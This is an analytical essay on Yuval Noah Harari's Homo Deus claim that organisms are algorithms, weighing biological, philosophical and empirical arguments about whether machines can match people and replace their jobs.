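# Yuval Noah Harari's claim that organisms are algorithms, and that AI can outperform and "hack" people

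## Harari's argument, step by step

Yuval Noah Harari is a historian at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, not a biologist or computer scientist. He did his doctoral research on Renaissance military memoirs. His book *Homo Deus: A Brief History of Tomorrow* is the sequel to *Sapiens*, his best-selling history of the human species. It came out in Hebrew in 2015, in Britain in September 2016 and in the United States in February 2017.

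Harari opens *Homo Deus* by predicting that humanity will pursue immortality, lasting happiness and godlike powers this century. But the reviewer for Public Discourse (2018) thought the book's title misleading, because Harari spends less effort on the future than on his thesis that living things are bundles of algorithms. He concludes from this that machines with no inner life could match or surpass people at almost anything, come to know people better than they know themselves, and end up making people's decisions for them.

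### The baboon and the lion

Much of Harari's argument depends on how broadly he defines "algorithm". He defines it as a "methodical set of steps" for calculating, solving a problem or reaching a decision. The website Heroic, in *#517 "Algorithm"*, quotes the passage where he adds that an algorithm is the method and not any particular calculation. For example, adding two numbers and halving the sum is an algorithm for finding their average, and using it to find that the average of 4 and 10 is 7 is a particular calculation.

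This definition doesn't require a computer, a programmer or a written rule. For Harari, a person runs on algorithms, just as a vending machine does. In a passage from page 85, reproduced in LitCharts' *Yuval Noah Harari Character Analysis*, he compares a human being to a vending machine that makes another vending machine when someone presses the right buttons. The vending machine works through gears and circuits, while people, pigs, otters and chickens work through sensations, emotions and, at least in humans, thoughts.

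His main example is a baboon that sees some bananas and a lion nearby. The baboon risks starving if it stays put and being eaten if it goes for the fruit. Which risk is greater depends on how hungry the baboon is, how much fruit there is, how close the lion is and how fast each animal can run. The baboon has to decide even though it can't set this out as a comparison of two probabilities, as a statistician could.

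In Harari's account, as Derek Sivers records it in reading notes on *Homo Deus*, the baboon calculates with its whole body. It feels hunger, its mouth waters at the bananas, and it trembles at the sight of the lion. These sensations last a split second, and they are the calculation. The result is also a feeling. The baboon's hair stands up, its muscles tense, it takes a deep breath and it charges. If the lion had been closer or the baboon less hungry, fear would presumably have stopped it from charging. Harari says natural selection made such feelings roughly accurate. Baboons with too much fear went hungry and those with too little got eaten, so the survivors passed on a level of fear in between. He calls decision processes that evolved this way organic algorithms.

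This is a strong claim. Harari is not saying that fear resembles a calculation, or that a calculation goes on somewhere behind the fear. He identifies the two. And he extends the point from baboons to people, whose sensations, emotions and desires make, he says, 99 per cent of their decisions. (That figure is a flourish, not a measurement.)

### The seven steps

In *The rise of the useless class*, an excerpt from the US edition of his book, Harari (2017) argues against the belief that humans will always keep some ability that machines cannot acquire. He calls this belief "wishful thinking" and sets out three numbered principles against it. Four further steps, from elsewhere in the book and from his talks, extend the argument to economics and politics. All seven are listed below as a single sequence.

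1. Organisms are algorithms. Every animal, *Homo sapiens* included, is an assemblage of organic algorithms that natural selection shaped over millions of years.
2. The material of the calculator makes no difference to the calculation. Two beads and two beads make four on an abacus of wood, iron or plastic.
3. Hence there is no reason to think that organic algorithms have abilities that non-organic ones could never "replicate or surpass".
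4. Intelligence separates from consciousness, so that machines solve problems without feeling anything.
5. Machines take over people's work, and a "useless class" appears.
6. Algorithms come to know us better than we know ourselves.
7. Authority over decisions passes from people to algorithms.

Philosophers call the second step substrate independence, the idea that a computation is the same whatever carries it out. The abacus example makes this obvious for arithmetic. But the idea applies to baboons and people only if step 1 is right and what their bodies do is calculate. Otherwise, what their bodies are made of matters to what they do.

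In step 3, Harari puts the burden of proof on anyone who thinks some human ability is permanently safe from AI, but he gives no date and does not promise that engineers will ever find the right algorithms. The first two steps support only parity, because silicon that runs the same calculation as flesh gets the same answer. To get from "replicate" to "surpass", Harari needs another premise about speed, capacity or data. He supplies one in *The Religion of Data*, an excerpt from the book's last chapter, where he writes that human algorithms evolved on the African savannah and can't handle this century's data flows, whereas electronic algorithms can grow to meet them.

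He also argues from experts' past mistakes. They keep saying that some skill will stay human "for ever", and computers often acquire it within a decade or two. For a long time computers could not recognise faces, which babies do easily, but they eventually learned to. In 2004 Frank Levy and Richard Murnane gave truck driving as an example of a job that no one could automate in the foreseeable future, and within ten years Google and Tesla were trying to automate it. This argument is inductive, and a reader who rejects step 1 can still find it persuasive.

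In step 4, Harari observes that until now only conscious beings could play chess, drive cars or diagnose diseases, so nobody had a practical reason to ask whether intelligence or consciousness mattered more. Machines now do these things, and he supposes they do so without experiencing anything. He writes, in a passage that LitCharts quotes, that for armies and corporations "intelligence is mandatory but consciousness is optional".

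This is in some tension with the baboon example. If the animal's fear is simply its calculation, then a machine that performs the same calculation should be afraid too. If the machine feels nothing, then the feeling of fear was never needed to produce the result. Harari leans towards the second option. Public Discourse reports that he raises the possibility that consciousness may be a kind of "mental pollution" that brains give off and that serves no function, an idea he calls worth considering even if it is untrue. He also concedes that science has not explained consciousness. Step 4 therefore rests more on observing what machines can do than on a theory of mind.

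Step 5 relies even less on biology. Harari points out that a robot hunter-gatherer would be immensely hard to build, since it would have to make spear points, find edible mushrooms, track a mammoth and dress wounds. A taxi driver or a cardiologist works in a much narrower niche. Most human qualities are redundant in most modern jobs, and a machine need only be better at the few that the job requires. Harari allows that new professions will appear, but says it will be hard to find ones that people do better than algorithms. Those who can't keep up would be unemployable, not just unemployed. He also cites job forecasts in support, but the reasoning about narrow niches is separate from them and doesn't depend on whether a cardiologist is an algorithm.

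Harari (2017) extends the argument to politics in *Homo Deus*, a Carnegie Council talk with the same title as his book. He says twentieth-century states, including dictatorships, built schools and hospitals for the masses because they needed soldiers and workers. Modern armies already rely on small professional forces and drones. If economies make the same shift, governments lose a selfish reason to look after most of their citizens, and people with no military or economic use also lose political power.

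In the sixth step, Harari argues that with enough data about a person, especially biometric data, and enough computing power, a company such as Google or Facebook could build an algorithm that knows the person better than they know themselves. In the same talk, he develops this idea using Amazon's e-reader, the Kindle. Amazon already recommends books based on what a customer has liked before. The Kindle also records which pages a reader takes slowly and where they give up. Face recognition would show when the reader laughs or gets bored, and sensors on the body would show how each sentence affects their blood pressure. A reader who finishes *War and Peace* soon forgets most of it, while Amazon keeps everything it has learned about the reader. Harari calls this sort of power "hacking humans".

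Harari has a philosophical reason for thinking that people know themselves poorly. A review in the journal Inference quotes his description of a human being as many different algorithms "lacking a single inner voice or a single self". If he is right, introspection has no single self to report on, and an outside observer with good records might well understand a person better than introspection can.

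Step 7 then follows from ordinary self-interest. Harari says the algorithm only has to be better than the average person, not perfect, and the average person chooses badly even in matters as large as what to study and whom to marry. His example is Google Maps. Drivers get stuck in traffic when they trust their gut at a junction and arrive on time when they follow the app, so after a few such trips they stop consulting their gut, without anyone forcing them to. But these drivers let the app choose only the route to a destination they picked themselves. Harari's argument also requires people to let an algorithm choose the destination, which is a bigger step.

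### Dataism

Dataism is Harari's name for the worldview that would make this transfer of authority seem right. In his account, authority in medieval Europe came from God, and people consulted scripture and priests. Humanism moved authority to human feelings, holding that the voter knows best, the customer is always right, and an act that makes people feel good and harms no one can't be wrong. Dataism moves it to whoever or whatever processes the most data.

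In Harari's fuller statement, Dataists see the universe as flows of data and value each thing by what it contributes to data processing. Their view grew out of biology after Darwin, which came to treat organisms as biochemical algorithms, and out of the electronic algorithms that engineers learned to build after Alan Turing described a general computing machine mathematically in the 1930s. Dataists add that the same mathematical laws govern both kinds of algorithm. They therefore see *King Lear* and the flu virus as two patterns of data flow that can be analyzed with the same tools, and human experience as a good algorithm for its time that better ones will replace.

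Dataism refers to both a description and a set of values. The description, that organisms process data, repeats step 1. The values are that information should flow freely, that more data processing is better than less, and that people matter to the extent that they help with it. Harari himself separates the two when he writes that Dataism began as a neutral scientific theory and is turning into a religion. The values do not follow from the description, since someone could accept that a baboon's fear is a calculation and still care about the baboon.

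### Does Harari assert the thesis or report it?

To refute the claim that organisms are algorithms, critics must first show that Harari makes it, which has proved awkward. Some of his statements are unqualified. He introduces the three principles as the "current scientific answer" to human wishful thinking. He spoke at Davos on 24 January 2018, in a session whose World Economic Forum page, *Will the Future Be Human?* (2018), lists him as a history professor. According to TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity*, he called "organisms are algorithms" the "big insight of modern life sciences" in that session. The Sociable's *How to hack a human 101* reports that he offered the same phrase as a summary of all biology since Darwin. In a lecture on the book, he credited it to "the best scientists in the world". *Are We Algorithms?*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats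 this as an appeal to authority where there is no consensus.

Elsewhere Harari distances himself from these ideas. In his *Financial Times* essay on Dataism, excerpted on the site Seenthis, he attributes it to "high-tech gurus and Silicon Valley prophets". According to the LitLovers reading guide, he concedes on page 399 that perhaps we are not algorithms. One of the questions he closes the book with is "Are organisms really just algorithms, and is life really just data processing?"

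Harari also hedges his forecasts. Michael Shermer's review in The American Scholar, *More Than Human*, quotes him asking readers to treat the scenarios as "possibilities rather than prophecies". Foresight International quotes him describing his predictions as a way to discuss "present day dilemmas" and inviting readers to bring about a different future. At the Carnegie Council, he told the audience that technology never determines how it is used, citing the very different ways North and South Korea used the same electricity.

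The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Homo Deus* remarks that Harari says he isn't prophesying, then makes a strong case for one very specific outcome. The Public Discourse reviewer asks how the closing question can be a real question when Harari has given readers no serious reason to doubt what he presents as settled science.

Darshana Narayanan, an evolutionary biologist with a doctorate from the Princeton Neuroscience Institute, makes the sharpest version of the charge in her 2022 Current Affairs essay, *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari*. She writes that Harari takes care to present Dataism as the Dataists' view, then does something "very sneaky" by telling readers that it may look like a fringe notion but "has already conquered most of the scientific establishment". This undoes his distancing, because lay readers have little choice but to believe what most scientists believe.

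Narayanan then looked up the note she takes to support the sentence. It lists four books: Kevin Kelly's *What Technology Wants*, César Hidalgo's *Why Information Grows*, Howard Bloom's *Global Brain* and Shawn DuBravac's *Digital Destiny*. She found that three of the four authors are a magazine publisher, a music publicist and a "trendcaster", not scientists. She also objects that Harari gives two journalists no credit for the word. David Brooks invented it, with the spelling "data-ism", and Steve Lohr made it the title of a 2015 book.

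How much the check of the note proves depends on what Harari meant the note to do. Four popular books are useless as evidence about the scientific establishment, and would be even if scientists had written all of them. They are reasonable choices if he meant them as examples of Dataist writing, and their authors' professions then hardly matter. But in that case they don't support the sentence about the establishment, and Narayanan's complaint about that sentence stands.

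Harari's caveats deserve some weight, and they cover part of the argument. "Possibilities rather than prophecies" applies to scenarios, so mainly to steps 5 to 7. Even there he makes an exception for the job market. Asked about forecasting at the Carnegie Council, he said that AI will change it fundamentally, and that this was a prediction he was "willing to stand behind". The caveat can't apply to step 1, because a statement about what organisms are is not a forecast. Harari qualifies that step only with the concession on page 399 and the closing question, and he asserts it plainly many times.

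Harari probably does not share the values of Dataism, and he seems to leave open whether organisms really are algorithms. But he says without hedging that the life sciences have concluded that they are. He calls this "current scientific dogma". The word "dogma" may be mildly critical, but this is still a factual claim about what biologists think, and it can be checked by asking them.

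## Are organisms algorithms?

The best evidence for Harari's claim about what biologists think comes from people who reject the idea. The philosopher of biology Daniel Nicholson (2013), in *Organisms*, counts the belief that organisms are machines among the most pervasive notions in modern biology, and spends the rest of the article arguing against it. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, describe computationalism, the view that agency and cognition are kinds of algorithmic computation, as "extremely popular and widespread", though they think it is false. However, *Bacteria as computers making computers* (2008) reports that the idea of cells as information-managing systems was generally poorly received. These are impressions rather than survey results, but they suggest that the idea is common in biology and far from settled, which is less than the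 "dogma" Harari describes.

A head count would not settle much anyway, because people who accept the sentence "organisms are algorithms" may not be accepting the same claim. It could mean any of these:

1. An algorithm can model what an organism does.
2. An organism's body or brain carries out algorithms.
3. An organism is nothing more than an algorithm.

The philosopher John Searle made a similar distinction in 1990. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* separates the question in its title from whether a computer could simulate the brain and whether the mind is a program.

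A process is not an algorithm just because a computer can simulate it accurately. To forecast the weather, a computer divides the atmosphere into boxes and repeatedly calculates the pressure, wind and moisture in each box a few minutes ahead. The simulated storm may be very accurate, but it produces no actual rain, and nobody concludes that the real storm consists of calculations. Jaeger and colleagues use the term "equivalence fallacy" for the mistake of simulating a process and then calling the process itself a computation. They add that when the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation in the 1930s, they were describing what a person does when following a rote procedure, not proposing a theory of brains or of nature in general.

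Some simulations, though, do the thing they simulate. A pocket calculator simulated on a laptop really adds, because adding is a calculation. If a baboon's weighing of hunger against fear is also a calculation, a machine that simulates it faithfully does the same weighing. If it is more like rain, the machine only describes it, as a weather simulation describes rain without producing any. Harari's argument that computers can match organisms works only if the baboon's weighing is a calculation, so he needs at least the claim that organisms carry out algorithms.

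### The case for the premise

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that natural selection is an algorithmic process. He meant that it works in any material, that each step is too simple to need intelligence, and that the steps reliably produce their result. He illustrated this with a coin-tossing tournament. If 1,024 people toss coins in pairs and the losers drop out each round, after ten rounds one person will have won ten tosses in a row without any skill. In natural selection, organisms vary, their offspring inherit the variations, and some variants leave more offspring than others. Over many generations, this produces bodies that look designed.

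Harari's story about baboons with the right amount of fear is an example of this process. But Dennett's argument is about what happens to populations over generations. The product of an algorithm need not be an algorithm itself, just as a loaf baked from a recipe is not a recipe. To show that organisms themselves carry out algorithms, Harari needs evidence about what goes on inside them.

Reproduction provides some support for the claim that organisms are algorithms. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann reasoned that a machine able to build copies of itself needs a stored description of itself. It must both follow this description as instructions and copy it into each new machine. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in a very similar way. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a researcher at Google, relies on von Neumann's reasoning in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) to argue that life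 has been computational from the start.

The brain offers a more detailed case. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed a method by which a machine learns to predict rewards. It keeps an estimate, V, of the reward still to come, and at each moment it calculates an error:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward just received, V(next) is the learner's current estimate of future reward, and V(now) is its estimate from a moment earlier. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to its old estimate, so that the error is smaller next time.

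The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded the firing of dopamine-releasing neurons in monkeys as the monkeys learned that a signal came before a drop of juice. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague argued that this firing behaves like δ. If we count the juice as worth 1 and ignore γ, then δ is 1 when juice arrives without warning, because the monkey expected nothing, and the neurons fire in a burst. Once the monkey has learned the signal, the signal raises its expectation from 0 to 1, so the burst comes at the signal. When the juice follows, δ is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and the firing stays at its ordinary rate. If the experimenter withholds the juice, δ is −1, and the firing drops at about the time the juice was due.

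So far the algorithm might be only a good model, like the forecaster's storm. But in 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested whether the dopamine signal drives learning, as it does in the algorithm. Rats that already know one cue for sugar water normally learn little about a second cue added later, because they already expect the sugar and so have no error to learn from. When the researchers activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue. This is good evidence that part of the brain carries out an error-correcting procedure, though researchers still argue over which one. Huijeong Jeong and colleagues reported in 2022 that dopamine release in mice fits better with an algorithm that works backwards from a reward to its likely cause. Both candidates are algorithms, so the dispute does little to help Harari's critics.

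The dopamine result concerns one signal from one small group of neurons, so it doesn't justify a general claim about thought, let alone one about otters and chickens. The review of *Homo Deus* in Inference quotes the machine-learning researcher Michael Jordan, who said in 2014 that for higher cognition "we have no idea how neurons are storing information" or what their algorithms are.

### Objections from biology

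According to Dataism, as Harari describes it, humans are superior to chickens only because they take in more data and process it with better algorithms, so a system that did this better than humans would be superior to them in the same way. Darshana Narayanan replies in Current Affairs that chickens take in more visual data than humans do. Human retinas have three kinds of colour receptor, while chickens have those plus a fourth for violet and some ultraviolet light, as well as specialised receptors that help them track motion. Their brains can process all of this information.

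This is a good reply to the idea of a single scale running from chickens through humans to machines, but it doesn't counter the claim that animals process data, which Narayanan assumes when describing the chicken.

She also argues against calling either species an algorithm because brains have bodies that live in a world, and living things change that world, a process biologists call niche construction. A beaver that dams a stream creates a lake, which changes the conditions for every other organism there. The wetland may last for centuries and change which traits natural selection favours in the beaver's descendants.

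Picturing an organism as a box that receives data and emits decisions leaves most of this out. A complete account of the beaver has to include the stream. But a robot that dammed a stream would change its surroundings too, and it would do so by running algorithms. The dam therefore counts against the claim that a beaver is only an algorithm, but leaves open whether the beaver uses algorithms when it builds. Narayanan also infers that it will be nearly impossible for algorithms to predict whom people will love or how well they will do at work. That may be true, but only tests of prediction can show it.

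Nicholson bases his case on a difference in purpose between machines and organisms. A machine serves its maker or user, while an organism acts to keep itself going, making and repairing its own parts. A thermostat still exists when someone switches it off, but an organism that stops operating falls apart. In the 1940s and 1950s, some founders of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, held that if a mechanical dog behaved like a living one, people had to attribute the same kind of purpose to both to be consistent. Nicholson replies that the same behaviour can have very different causes. His example is the engineer Jacques de Vaucanson's eighteenth-century mechanical duck, which ate grain and later excreted, and which influenced physiologists' debates about digestion. An examination after Vaucanson's death showed that the grain never reached the tail end, which was loaded with fake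 droppings before each show.

The duck is a fair warning against judging by inputs and outputs alone. It matters less for dopamine, where researchers looked inside. Nor does the difference in purpose rule out algorithms, because a baboon could perfectly well calculate on its own behalf. What Nicholson does damage is Harari's comparison between people and vending machines, and with it the claim that an organism is only an algorithm. An algorithm doesn't heal or starve. (His line does not run between the natural and the artificial, either. He grants that a synthetic cell able to maintain itself would have purposes of its own.)

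His later work addresses the idea of a program more directly. *Is the cell really a machine?* (Nicholson, 2019) argues that older laboratory methods made cells look like neat factories because researchers had to fix or dry them to see anything. Methods that track single molecules in living cells show structures in constant turnover, protein complexes that form and dissolve, and transport that exploits the random jostling of molecules. Randomness alone doesn't refute Harari's claim, since computer scientists often write algorithms that use chance. But *The Organism as a System* (Nicholson, 2026) argues that the comparison with computers presupposes a clear separation of software from hardware, and that organisms have none. If the procedure can't be separated from the material, the abacus is a poor model for the cell, because there may be no procedure that could also run in plastic.

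Nicholson draws in that article on Paul Weiss, a twentieth-century experimental biologist. Weiss imagined measuring how much each part of a living system fluctuates over a period, and how much the whole does. He expected to find

V(whole) ≪ v(a) + v(b) + … + v(n)

where each v is the variance of one part. If the whole were just the sum of its parts, and they varied independently, the two sides would be equal. The inequality suggests that changes in some parts make up for changes in others. Newts give a striking example. In the 1940s the biologist Gerhard Fankhauser produced newt embryos with abnormal numbers of chromosome sets, which alters the size of the cells. A cross-section of a certain kidney duct takes three to five cells in an ordinary embryo. In embryos with five chromosome sets it took one to three much larger ones, and the duct came out the same size.

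An embryo following rigid cell-by-cell instructions could hardly manage this. Weiss compared such instructions to written driving directions, which fail at the first closed road, whereas a driver who keeps asking the locals gets there. But asking at each junction is also a method, and engineers routinely build such feedback into algorithms. Harari's definition is broad enough to include it. So the newts are evidence against a simple genetic program, and against much popular writing about DNA, more than against Harari.

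Nicholson concedes that some functions, including DNA replication, muscle contraction and nerve reflexes, do proceed through tightly controlled sequences of molecular steps. He thinks evolution "froze" these sequences out of something more fluid, and he denies that an organism is a bundle of them. He also grants that machine metaphors help researchers, but warns that a useful idea need not be true. Biologists continue to find such metaphors useful. Nerlich (2019) points to an article by William Sullivan and Doug Kellogg that applies engineering principles to cell biology and appeared at about the same time as Nicholson's article on the cell.

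Jaeger and colleagues make the biologists' most direct objection to the idea that organisms are algorithms. They say that an algorithm operates in a "small world", where someone has already defined what counts as a problem, a move and a solution, while organisms live in a "large world" with an indefinite number of things to notice. Before a baboon can weigh the bananas against the lion, it has to pick them out as relevant and ignore things like the shapes of the clouds. Jaeger and colleagues call this relevance realization.

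They argue that no algorithm could do all of it. An algorithm would have to search the features that might be relevant, but nobody can list these in advance. Deciding where to search also requires judging what is relevant, which would need another algorithm, and so on without end. Rules of thumb don't help, because the animal must first recognise which rule suits its situation. They conclude that organisms cope by some other means, and trace this ability to the fact that an organism constantly remakes itself and can die, so that things are good or bad for it.

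The weak point is that the regress also threatens organisms, unless something stops it. In the simplest case, a bacterium swimming towards sugar, Jaeger and colleagues say it is stopped by an "evolved automatism": natural selection has settled what is food and what is poison. It seems an algorithm could work this way too. If selection can settle what matters to a bacterium, a programmer or training can presumably settle what a machine attends to. Jaeger and colleagues would answer that the machine's goals still come from outside. That may be right, but it concerns whose goals they are and doesn't show that picking out the relevant features is not a calculation. They also say that algorithms can solve only problems that their rules encode "explicitly or implicitly". The word "implicitly" makes this claim hard to test, because a defender can attribute anything a trained system does to something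 implicit in its training.

They compare their conclusion to the logician Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable. Similarly, they say, a formal model can approximate parts of an organism but never describe it completely. This is plausible, and it is a reason to doubt that a baboon could be modeled perfectly, but storms can't be modeled perfectly either.

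### Could a wall run a program?

Philosophers have worried about the reverse problem, that computing may be so common that saying organisms compute means nothing. Shagrir sets out the two best-known versions in *computation implementation cognition*. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states according to a table of rules. Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him was running WordStar, an early word processor.

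A small example shows how Putnam's trick works. Suppose an automaton alternates between two states, A and B, and someone watches a rock for four minutes. The rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, because it warms, cools and loses atoms. The observer uses "A" for whatever conditions it was in during the first and third minutes, and "B" for those in the second and fourth. The rock has then gone through A, B, A, B, as the automaton's table requires. The same method works for longer tables.

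In The New York Review of Books, Searle wrote that brains are computers in a trivial sense, because people can describe almost anything in computational terms. He said nobody had yet given a clear meaning to the question of whether brains are intrinsically computers, though he did not say that nobody could.

David Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, tried to supply one. For Chalmers, a system implements a computation only if its causal structure mirrors the computation's structure. The system must be one that would have moved to the right state even if it had started in a different state or received a different input. A rock doesn't qualify just because it passed through conditions that someone later labelled A and B. Where the computation has many interacting components, separate parts of the system must correspond to them. By this standard, very few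 things implement any computation of interest, and a wall does not implement WordStar.

Mark Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, objected to the appeal to what a system would have done. He defended a weaker version of Putnam's conclusion, that over a limited time any such system implements the sequence of states that an automaton goes through on a particular run. His objection may matter to a theory of consciousness, where one can doubt that events that never happened make any difference, but it matters less to whether something calculates. A device that always displays 7 gives the right average for 4 and 10, but we wouldn't say it was averaging, because it would have displayed 7 for any other numbers too.

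Chalmers's standard is also close to what experimenters apply in practice. Schultz withheld the juice and saw the neurons' firing drop, as the equation required, rather than simply labeling the firing after the fact. Steinberg and Janak changed the signal and saw the learning change, whereas no one has done a comparable experiment with a wall.

### Berlinski's dilemma

David Berlinski, an American writer whose books include a history of the algorithm, criticized Harari's loose use of the word in his Inference review. He argued that emotions are not algorithms in the precise sense, and that calling them algorithms in a looser sense is pointless. One can transfer an algorithm from one machine to another, he argued, but nobody else can feel the pain in his stubbed toe. He added that an algorithm can exist without ever running, while an emotion can't exist unless someone feels it.

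These differences are real, and they refute the literal statement that emotions are biochemical algorithms. Harari could reply by giving up the slogan. He distinguishes a method from a particular calculation that uses it, so he could say that a baboon's fear on a given afternoon is one run of an algorithm. Like an emotion, a run can't move to another machine or exist without happening. Whether fear is even a run of an algorithm is a further question, which depends on consciousness. The objection that the claim is pointless is harder to answer. On Harari's definition, nearly any regular process might count as an algorithm, and such a broad claim can't support conclusions about what silicon will do. The claim needs to be made more precise, in the sort of way Chalmers proposed, and then supported with evidence for each process.

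Tom Payne, who writes about the ancient world, responded to the review in a letter to Inference. He agreed that people are unlikely to be reducible to algorithms, but thought Berlinski had missed how cautious Harari can be, and read the book as a set of chilling thought experiments. Berlinski replied that "an animal is not a machine" and that an abacus is a tool, like a hammer, which serves human ends and does not know that two and two make four. This is Nicholson's point about purpose, and it has the same limit. Siddhartha Mukherjee, an oncologist who has written a history of genetics, reviewed the book more favorably in the *New York Times* in 2017. *Homo Deus* had not wholly convinced him, but he recommended it as essential to anyone who thinks about the future.

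The claim that organisms carry out some algorithms is well supported for particular processes, such as learning from reward, but unproven for most of what a baboon or a person does. Algorithms can also model much of an organism's behaviour, but they can model a storm's too, so this doesn't show that an organism is an algorithm. Harari's slogan means that an organism is nothing more than an algorithm, which even the best evidence for his view doesn't come close to establishing. He can therefore infer that computers could do what organisms do only one ability at a time, where someone has shown that the ability is a calculation.

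## Can machines outperform people without being conscious?

### What the abacus proves

Nobody disputes that arithmetic has the substrate independence that Harari illustrates with his abacus. The neuroscientist Anil Seth prefers to call it substrate flexibility, because some materials, such as cheese, make poor computers (*The Mythology Of Conscious AI*).

The principle covers what is possible, but not the date, cost, speed or energy use. A language model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce one word. Someone with an abacus could do the same arithmetic and get the same word, but at one operation a second it would take more than six thousand years. Seth notes that an algorithm stays the same whether a microsecond or a million years passes between steps. The time between steps matters a great deal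 to the baboon, which has to act before the lion reaches it.

If organisms aren't algorithms, Harari loses his reason for thinking that machines can match them, but machines may still be able to. One of Seth's own examples is a device that wasn't an algorithm but whose job an algorithm can do. The device, called a governor, kept an old steam engine's speed steady without calculating anything. As the engine sped up, two heavy balls swung outwards and closed a valve. Seth says that a version that measured the speed and computed a correction would be hopelessly inefficient, but car makers now regulate engines in much that way, with sensors and a small computer.

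### Would some work need a conscious worker?

David Hodgson, an Australian appeal judge who also wrote philosophy, thought that people can reason in ways no algorithm can. A judge may hear two witnesses who both seem honest contradict each other, then read a letter from the time that fits neither account. No formal rule fixes how much weight to give each piece of evidence. Hodgson called this plausible reasoning, and held that people do it by consciously taking in the situation as a whole. He argued that no law could dictate their response, because each such whole is unique and laws apply only to classes of things. He also thought evolution was unlikely to have favoured consciousness if it had no role.

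The legal scholar McCay (2018), in *The Value of Consciousness and Free Will in a Technological Dystopia*, applies Hodgson's theory to Harari's forecasts. He doesn't defend the theory, but says that if it is right, people will keep their economic value wherever work involves weighing different kinds of considerations, as it does for judges, architects and social workers. Harari accepts the general point, writing in a passage McCay quotes that if organisms work in an inherently different way from algorithms, computers "will not be able to understand us and direct our life".

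A case can be unique and still fall under a rule, so Hodgson's inference fails. A rule can cover a new case that shares features with old ones, just as the method for averaging two numbers works for pairs that nobody has averaged before. And even if consciousness does the weighing of considerations in people, something else might do it in a machine. McCay also offers a weaker, testable version of the argument, that such weighing may be very hard to engineer, which would delay the worst effects on jobs.

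### Driving, diagnosis, proofs and poems

Harari's argument from narrow niches needs no biology. A machine only has to beat people at the particular skills a job uses.

Diagnosis is a good test for both Harari and McCay because a doctor has to weigh a patient's vague story against a blood result and decide whether another test is worth its cost. In *Building Medical Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI (2026) tested its system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians on simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the physicians, who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80 per cent and the physicians 47 per cent.

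The first comparison is a little unfair to doctors, since a hospital would send its hardest cases to specialists. The second is closer to the everyday work Harari expected machines to take over. Neither required anyone to examine a patient or persuade one to take the pills, but Harari was right about the skill he named.

Harari said in 2017 that people disagreed only about whether self-driving vehicles would spread within five, ten or fifteen years. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, has since carried paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues (2025) compared 56.7 million of Waymo's driverless miles, driven up to January 2025, with human driving in the same areas. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, and 92 per cent fewer that injured pedestrians. The researchers work for Waymo, and serious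 crashes are so rare that the 85 per cent figure has a wide margin of error. The cars also drive only in areas the company has chosen and mapped. This limits the result but also fits Harari's argument, because the cars work in an even narrower niche than human drivers do.

Mathematics offers stronger evidence against the view that machines can do only routine work. In November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a method for finding the set of links that connects a whole network with the lowest total weight. Its running time grows only in proportion to the network's size, and it doesn't rely on chance. Researchers had sought such a method for decades. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The researchers verified, simplified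 and clarified those ideas.

Harari also denies that art is safe from machines. According to the life sciences, he writes, art comes from organic algorithms recognising mathematical patterns, so other algorithms could master it. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) ran a more modest test, asking people with no special knowledge of poetry to tell poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers were right 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than guessing, and in a second experiment readers generally rated the imitations higher. These experiments don't show whether poets are algorithms. Pleasing casual readers with imitations is also some way short of mastering art, though it is more than many people expected of a machine.

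Porter and Machery also found that readers rated poems lower when told that AI had written them. The neuroscientist Irene Tracey made a similar point while chairing Harari's session at Davos in January 2026. In the transcript published with Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), she says that people still watch the Olympics although machines are faster, and that she would value Harari's book more than an AI's. Harari replied by asking whether she would follow a human financial adviser with a life story or an AI that had none but gave better advice. Each picked an example that suited their argument. People buy financial advice for the result, but they may value a novel or a race partly because a person wrote it or ran it. It is hard to say how many jobs are like the novelist's, but probably not most of them.

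### From tasks to jobs

A machine can outperform people at a task without anyone losing a job. Harari treats better performance and job loss as the same thing when he cites Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, Oxford researchers who estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk from computers. He reports a 99 per cent probability that telemarketers will lose their jobs to algorithms by 2033.

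Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers might become technically able to do over perhaps a decade or two. They expressly declined to estimate how many jobs would actually be lost. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they judged whether computers could do each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those judgements, using how much dexterity, originality and social skill each occupation required, and applied it to 702 occupations. They classed an occupation as high risk if the model gave it a probability of being automatable above 70 per cent.

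Their method also treats everyone in an occupation as doing the same work. Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) looked instead at the tasks individual workers reported, and put only about 9 per cent of jobs at high risk of automation. Many people in occupations rated high-risk spent part of their day on tasks that were hard to automate, such as dealing with customers face to face. This weakens Harari's picture of the narrow specialist. A taxi driver's work is narrower than a hunter-gatherer's, but it may still include lifting a wheelchair into the boot.

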